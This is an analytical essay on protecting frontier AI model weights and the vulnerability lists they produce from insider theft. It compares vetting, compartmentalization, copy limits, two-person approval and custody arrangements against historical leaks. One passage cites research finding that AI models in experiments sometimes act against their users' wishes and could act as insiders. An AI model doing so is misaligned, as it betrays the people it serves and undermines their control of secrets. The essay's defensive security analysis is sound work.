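Ten thousand flaws in seven weeks is about 200 a day. Just Security writes that organizations have long taken weeks to months to install a patch after its release. If it takes 60 days to get from discovery to installation, about 12,000 serious flaws are open at once, and nearly everything the Glasswing partners had found by late May was still usable somewhere. If it takes 19 days, about 3,800 are open. Both figures are rough and assume that the pace of the first seven weeks continues.

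Most of these flaws would never hurt anyone. Historically, attackers have exploited only 5% to 6% of known vulnerabilities, according to Just Security, partly because writing an exploit took skilled people a long time. That share will probably rise as models write more of the exploits. Even at 5%, attackers would exploit 600 flaws from a leaked list of 12,000.

Such a list is far easier to steal than a model. If each of the 12,000 entries took up 100 kilobytes, the whole list would be 1.2 gigabytes. The 10-megabit connection that would take nine days to transmit a terabyte would transmit the list in 16 minutes. To use the list, a thief wouldn't need AI chips or time to get an unfamiliar model running.

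The list also stays dangerous for a while after the fixes come out. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). An agency would have to guard its own reports for at least as long.

The government can reduce *T*, and so shrink the list, by telling software makers about flaws promptly. But *T* is very large for the flaws it keeps for its own operations. Suppose an agency finds 200 serious flaws a day with a model, reports 99% of them, and keeps the rest for five years, about as long as the NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue. It would end up with about 3,650 secret flaws, 18 times the number of exploits RAND's researchers had to study. Other people with good models would find some of them first, but a thief who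 got the list early would have a much better haul than the Shadow Brokers did. The agency would not need a copy of the weights to produce this list.

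## What vetting, compartmentalization and custody design could have stopped

Schulte, Martin, Pho and Williams all had permission to work with the files they took. Governments try to prevent such thefts by checking people before and after they get access (vetting) and by limiting what each person can reach (compartmentalization). With a model, a government can also choose who holds the weights and how hard the weights are to copy.

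### Clearances and continuous checks

A US security clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, such as Top Secret. To see any particular secret, the person must also have a "need to know", meaning a job-related reason to see it.

RAND describes up to six steps in the process:

1. An employer makes a conditional job offer and, if necessary, sponsors the person for a clearance.
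2. The applicant fills in a questionnaire and may give fingerprints.
3. Officials do an initial screening and sometimes grant an interim clearance.
4. Investigators look into the applicant's background and may hold an interview.
5. An adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible.
6. The person enters continuous vetting.

Investigators previously rechecked people with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten, according to the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense). Continuous vetting replaces those rechecks with automatic searches of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. Alerts go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's background investigations. DCSA staff decide whether an alert is valid, investigate if necessary, and then uphold, suspend or revoke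 the clearance (DCSA, 2022). Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) describes an alert about an employee wanted for attempted murder, which came five and a half years before the next scheduled recheck.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment website, reports that about 5.5 million people were eligible for a clearance in early fiscal 2026, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had jobs that gave them access to classified information. These Pentagon figures exclude the NSA and three other intelligence agencies. Contractors' employees make up about a quarter of the people in continuous vetting. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) gives their number as 948,000, while ClearanceJobs reports 984,000 from the same meeting. Two digits were probably swapped in one of the figures.

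DCSA (2021) counted 44,000 valid alerts from the checks about 16,000 people, mostly over crime or money, and 43% of the alerts covered things the government didn't already know. Everyone in a national security position now gets continuous checks, but the full version of the system isn't due until fiscal 2028. In mid-2026 the officials in charge rated their own progress on managing risk as "Poor", according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts waiting for an investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

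Vetting turns away few people. An official told a March 2026 meeting that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). People with bad records may not apply, so the high rate doesn't prove the checks are lax. The Energy Department, which could demand model weights under S. 2938, has nearly 121,000 cleared employees under continuous checks. It reinvestigates them only when it can't resolve an alert or something they reported about themselves.

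These numbers don't measure how many thefts vetting prevents, and nobody can count the leaks that rejected applicants would have caused. But a rough calculation shows how hard it is to find a leaker through vetting alerts. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or about 45 a year for a group of 1,000. Suppose that one person in 10,000 leaks something each year. Over ten years, the group would produce about 450 alerts and, on average, one leaker. Even if every leaker set off an alert, investigators would have to recognize the one that mattered among 450.

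### What the checks missed

Schulte passed the background investigation and polygraph that the CIA requires of its staff. The checks didn't uncover the child sexual abuse images that prosecutors said he collected while he worked there. The most useful warning came when his managers caught him restoring his administrator rights, but they left him on the network.

Martin kept his clearances for two decades. The New York Times reported after his arrest that his record included a drunk-driving arrest, unpaid taxes and a computer-harassment charge. Continuous vetting searches for this kind of record, so it might have led someone to look at him more closely. It would also have flagged thousands of people with similar problems who never took anything home.

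Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, which puts its staff through Australia's most intrusive vetting. Database checks had little chance of catching him, since purchases of watches and jewelry that might have looked suspicious for a junior analyst would not have stood out for a well-paid executive.

Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts, had access to many secrets he did not need for his job. From about February 2022 he posted secrets on the chat platform Discord, first by retyping them and later by photographing documents he had taken home. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

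He needed access to a Top Secret network to maintain it, but he didn't need to read the intelligence on it. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), some people in the wing believed that a clearance and an account gave them permission to read anything they could find. The unit encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered.

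Teixeira's background check had turned up some negative information. The adjudicators approved him anyway, in June 2021, and didn't pass the details to his unit. His colleagues then saw plenty for themselves:

- In the summer of 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence reports.
- In September, a colleague saw him copying from them onto a sticky note. A supervisor told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did.
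- In October, he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to know secrets he had no reason to know.
- In January 2023, after two orders to stop, he was reading intelligence again.

Three people who knew they had to report security incidents to security officials deliberately held back the full details. Some members of the unit feared that the officials would "overreact". The Air Force Inspector General thought a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. The leaker could also work for hours without supervision on night shifts, and nothing restricted what he printed. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel.

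The people who worked near Schulte and Teixeira had better evidence about them than any database contained. An agency holding a frontier model would therefore need staff willing to report a colleague, and a security office they trust not to overreact.

### How much it helps to trust fewer people

Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a chance *r* of leaking the secret in any year, and that they act independently. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is

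$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak is 9.5% with 1,000 people and 0.5% with 50. Over five years, the risks are 39% and 2.5%. Better vetting would lower each person's chance of leaking the model, but it would have to make that chance twenty times smaller to help as much as cutting the group from 1,000 to 50. Halving it would still leave the larger group with a yearly risk of 4.9%.

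The real value of *r* is unknown. If it were 1 in 10,000, the roughly 2.3 million people who have access, by the Pentagon's figures, would include about 230 leakers a year, far more than US prosecutors charge. So either the average risk is lower or most leakers are never caught. The risk may be higher for people who handle something they could sell for millions.

A small group can still include a thief. According to an FBI affidavit, fewer than 200 people worked in Schulte's part of the CIA. With the same illustrative *r*, the group's risk of a theft would be at most 2% a year.

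### The Manhattan Project and Klaus Fuchs

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most didn't know what they were making. The rule limited what some spies could give away. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, passed Soviet intelligence rough sketches of parts he had helped make, but he didn't understand the whole weapon.

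Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the United States with a group of British scientists. He worked first on uranium enrichment and then, from August 1944, on implosion in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Implosion uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design.

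Groves's rule could not have stopped Fuchs, because he needed the central secret to do his work, but vetting might have. British security officers had reports of his communist connections but didn't consider them serious enough to exclude him, and the Americans accepted Britain's word that he was reliable. He confessed in 1950, more than four years after he gave the courier the most important material.

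Compartmentalization also nearly caused an accident. Workers at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the bomb, but they hadn't been allowed to learn enough physics to realize that storing too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, then sent Richard Feynman to explain it to the plant's staff.

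### What can be divided in a model

A model's weights are more like Fuchs's knowledge than Greenglass's sketches, because one file contains nearly everything a thief wants. The thief would need all or nearly all of the file, but splitting it between two buildings would help less than that suggests, because someone with most of it might be able to repair it. In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues found that they could remove up to half the layers of some open-weight models with little effect on their question-answering scores. Encrypting the whole file and splitting the key is safer.

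Luckily, nobody has to be able to copy the weights in order to use the model, whereas Fuchs had to understand implosion to work on it. An agency can therefore divide the work around the file:

- **Machines.** Administrators can keep the computers running without holding the key to the weights or reading the analysts' work. Teixeira's unit failed to make this separation.
- **Keys.** The people who approve loading the model don't need accounts on it.
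- **Requests and answers.** Analysts need an interface, not access to the disks.
- **Test results.** A team that tests the model's knowledge of biology doesn't need the results of the hacking tests.
- **Exploits.** The agency can store them separately for each operation, unlike the CIA's single archive.
- **Logs.** Someone outside all the other groups can keep and read the records of who did what.

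The model itself can undo these divisions if it can search every file on a network, because an analyst could then ask it for material the analyst isn't allowed to open. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should treat AI models as possible insiders, since the models have authorized access and sometimes act against their users' wishes. Most rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model. The paper mainly cites behavior in experiments, which doesn't show how often a model would leak secrets in an agency. However often that would happen, an agency should give the model only the permissions of whoever is using it, which is easy to do.

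### What these precautions cost

Vetting staff and accrediting secure facilities can take months. In spring 2026, DCSA took an average of 82 days to investigate people for the most sensitive positions, against a target of 45. GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, considers the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight, so the true delays may differ. An industry representative at the March 2026 meeting said that new secure facilities were waiting 12 to 18 months for accreditation.

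Open-weight models catch up with frontier models in about half a year, so an agency that started hiring and building only when a dangerous model appeared would finish after much of the danger from a theft had passed. It needs to have the staff and the building ready beforehand. It could let people start work before their checks are complete, as about 80% of newly vetted workers do, but that would defeat the purpose of vetting anyone who could copy the weights.

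Secrecy can also hide warnings. Teixeira's unit didn't know what his background check had found, and the security office didn't know what his unit had seen. Similarly, a hacking team testing a model might get a result that a biology tester could recognize as dangerous but isn't allowed to read.

A small group also gets less outside scrutiny. If fifty cleared people test a model in secret, independent researchers can't point out badly designed tests, and the developer may never hear about a flaw it could have fixed. In a closed group, the person who checks for theft may also be the thief, as Williams was at Trenchant.

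### Which leaks each measure could have stopped

The table gives a judgment for each known leak. "Likely" means the measure would probably have prevented all or most of the theft. "Sooner" means it would probably have revealed the theft earlier. "Weights only" means the thief would still have taken the secrets but couldn't have taken a frontier model with them, because the developer would have kept the model elsewhere. Coruna is missing because nobody has established how it leaked.

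| Leak | Vetting | Fewer people | Two-person approval | Logging | Limits on copying | Contractor controls | Weights left with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps | Unknown | Unknown | Weights only |
| Martin | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Sooner | Likely | Likely | Weights only |
| Pho | No | No | Likely | Sooner | Likely | No | Weights only |
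| Schulte | Perhaps | No | Likely | Sooner | Likely | No | Weights only |
| Williams | No | No | Likely | Sooner | Likely | Perhaps | No |
| Teixeira | Perhaps | Likely | Perhaps | Sooner | Perhaps | No | Weights only |
| NSA tools copied by Chinese groups | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Meta and Mistral models | Perhaps | Likely | Perhaps | No | Likely | Perhaps | Likely |

**Limits on copying** have the best record. Neither Trenchant's network nor the CIA's effectively stopped people from using portable drives. Computers with no usable ports and a low cap on outgoing data would have blocked the easiest ways to take files out. Martin and Pho also took papers, which such limits don't affect. Teixeira began by retyping what he read, which would be impossible with a terabyte of model weights. Limits on copying should therefore work better against the theft of a model than they would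 have against most of these leaks.

**Two-person approval** means that nobody can copy a sensitive file or change access rights alone. Schulte worked after his colleagues had gone home, and Williams and Pho apparently worked alone too. The NSA announced this rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Snowden's leak. Pho still took material home until 2015, and Martin until 2016, so the rule evidently didn't cover everything they could reach. Two-person approval also depends on the second person paying attention. If that person approves one improper request in ten without looking, the rule cuts the risk by at most a factor of ten, from 0.5% to 0.05% in the example with 50 people.

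**Logging** mostly helps end a leak sooner. Good logs might have revealed the thefts by Schulte and Martin much earlier, but a thief needs only minutes to copy a model's weights. Logs are useful only if the people they record can't delete them, as Schulte did, or give orders to the investigators, as Williams did.

Giving fewer people access would have helped most with Teixeira, who had no need for the intelligence he read, and with Meta's model, which Meta shared with many outside researchers. Pho, Schulte and Williams would probably still have had access, since they built the tools or managed the people who did. Stricter compartments would still have reduced what Schulte could take.

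**Vetting** has no "Likely" rating in the table. The table includes only cases that vetting failed to stop, so it shows that vetting isn't enough by itself, but not how many leaks vetting prevented.

Contractor controls include exit searches, a shared record of security problems across employers, and outside investigators. Martin worked for at least seven companies, so each had only a partial view of him. An outside investigator would have made it harder for Williams to steer suspicion away from himself, though the government would first have had to notice the theft.

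**Leaving the weights with the developer** would have kept them away from thieves inside the agencies. It would probably also have prevented the Meta and Mistral leaks, which came from copies held by others. It would not have stopped Williams, who stole from the company that made the exploits, and it would not protect weights from a similar insider at an AI company.

None of the measures would have kept Chinese groups from copying NSA tools, if Symantec is right that they captured the tools during attacks.

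### Four arrangements compared

The table's last column shows how freely the government can use the model without anyone else's permission. In all four arrangements, the developer's copy can still leak unless the developer gives it up, and whatever government staff make with the model can leak too.

| Arrangement | Further leak paths it leaves open | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at an agency | Agency insiders, contractors, forgotten backups | Fast in daily use, slow to prepare | High |
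| Copy at a national laboratory | Laboratory insiders, the managing contractor, forgotten backups | Slower for other agencies | Fairly high |
| Jointly controlled copy | Attacks on the sealed hardware, key holders acting together | Slow, because two parties must approve changes | Shared |
| No government copy | Stolen accounts, government connections to the developer | Fast to start, but can stop overnight | Low |

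**A copy at an agency** leaves open the paths that Schulte and Martin used, so its security depends on the agency enforcing the measures in the earlier table. The insider risk to the weights depends mainly on how many people can copy the file. If 1,000 analysts use the model through an interface and only 50 administrators can reach the weights, the illustrative risk to the weights is 0.5% a year, not 9.5%. But all the analysts can still take exploits, so the risk to the exploits stays near 9.5% unless the agency divides access to them too. S. 5061 doesn't require the agency to restrict access to the weights or divide access to the exploits. The benefit of this option is that the agency could use the model on its secret data every day, and no developer could switch it off.

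**A copy at a national laboratory** could be easier to contain. The laboratory can keep the model on one machine, away from the agencies that conduct hacking operations, and its staff are used to guarding designs that no patch can make harmless after a leak. But in the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, moved nuclear weapons codes to an unclassified network and copied them to portable tapes. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, and prosecutors never showed that he had given the codes to anyone. Lee's method resembled Williams's, though his motive did not, and limits on copying would probably have stopped both. Under this arrangement, other agencies have to send their work to the laboratory or wait for time on the machine. If the laboratory sends them copies instead, several agencies will each hold the model, which removes the advantage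 of keeping it on one machine.

**A jointly controlled copy**, kept in a sealed machine with a split key, would be the hardest kind of government copy for someone like Schulte to steal, though a skilled intelligence service might still break the hardware. Either party could also stop the work, which would be tolerable during a month of testing but a serious problem during a cyberattack.

**If the government holds no copy of the weights**, testing can begin without a new secure building, and agency insiders have no weights to steal. But the government has to accept limits on classified work and the risk of losing the service, as parts of the NSA did in June. The developer's own insiders also remain a danger, and the government could help most with that. *AI Security Priorities* calls for vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Vetting company staff this way, along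 with limits on copying and two-person approval, would protect the developer's copy, which exists under every arrangement.
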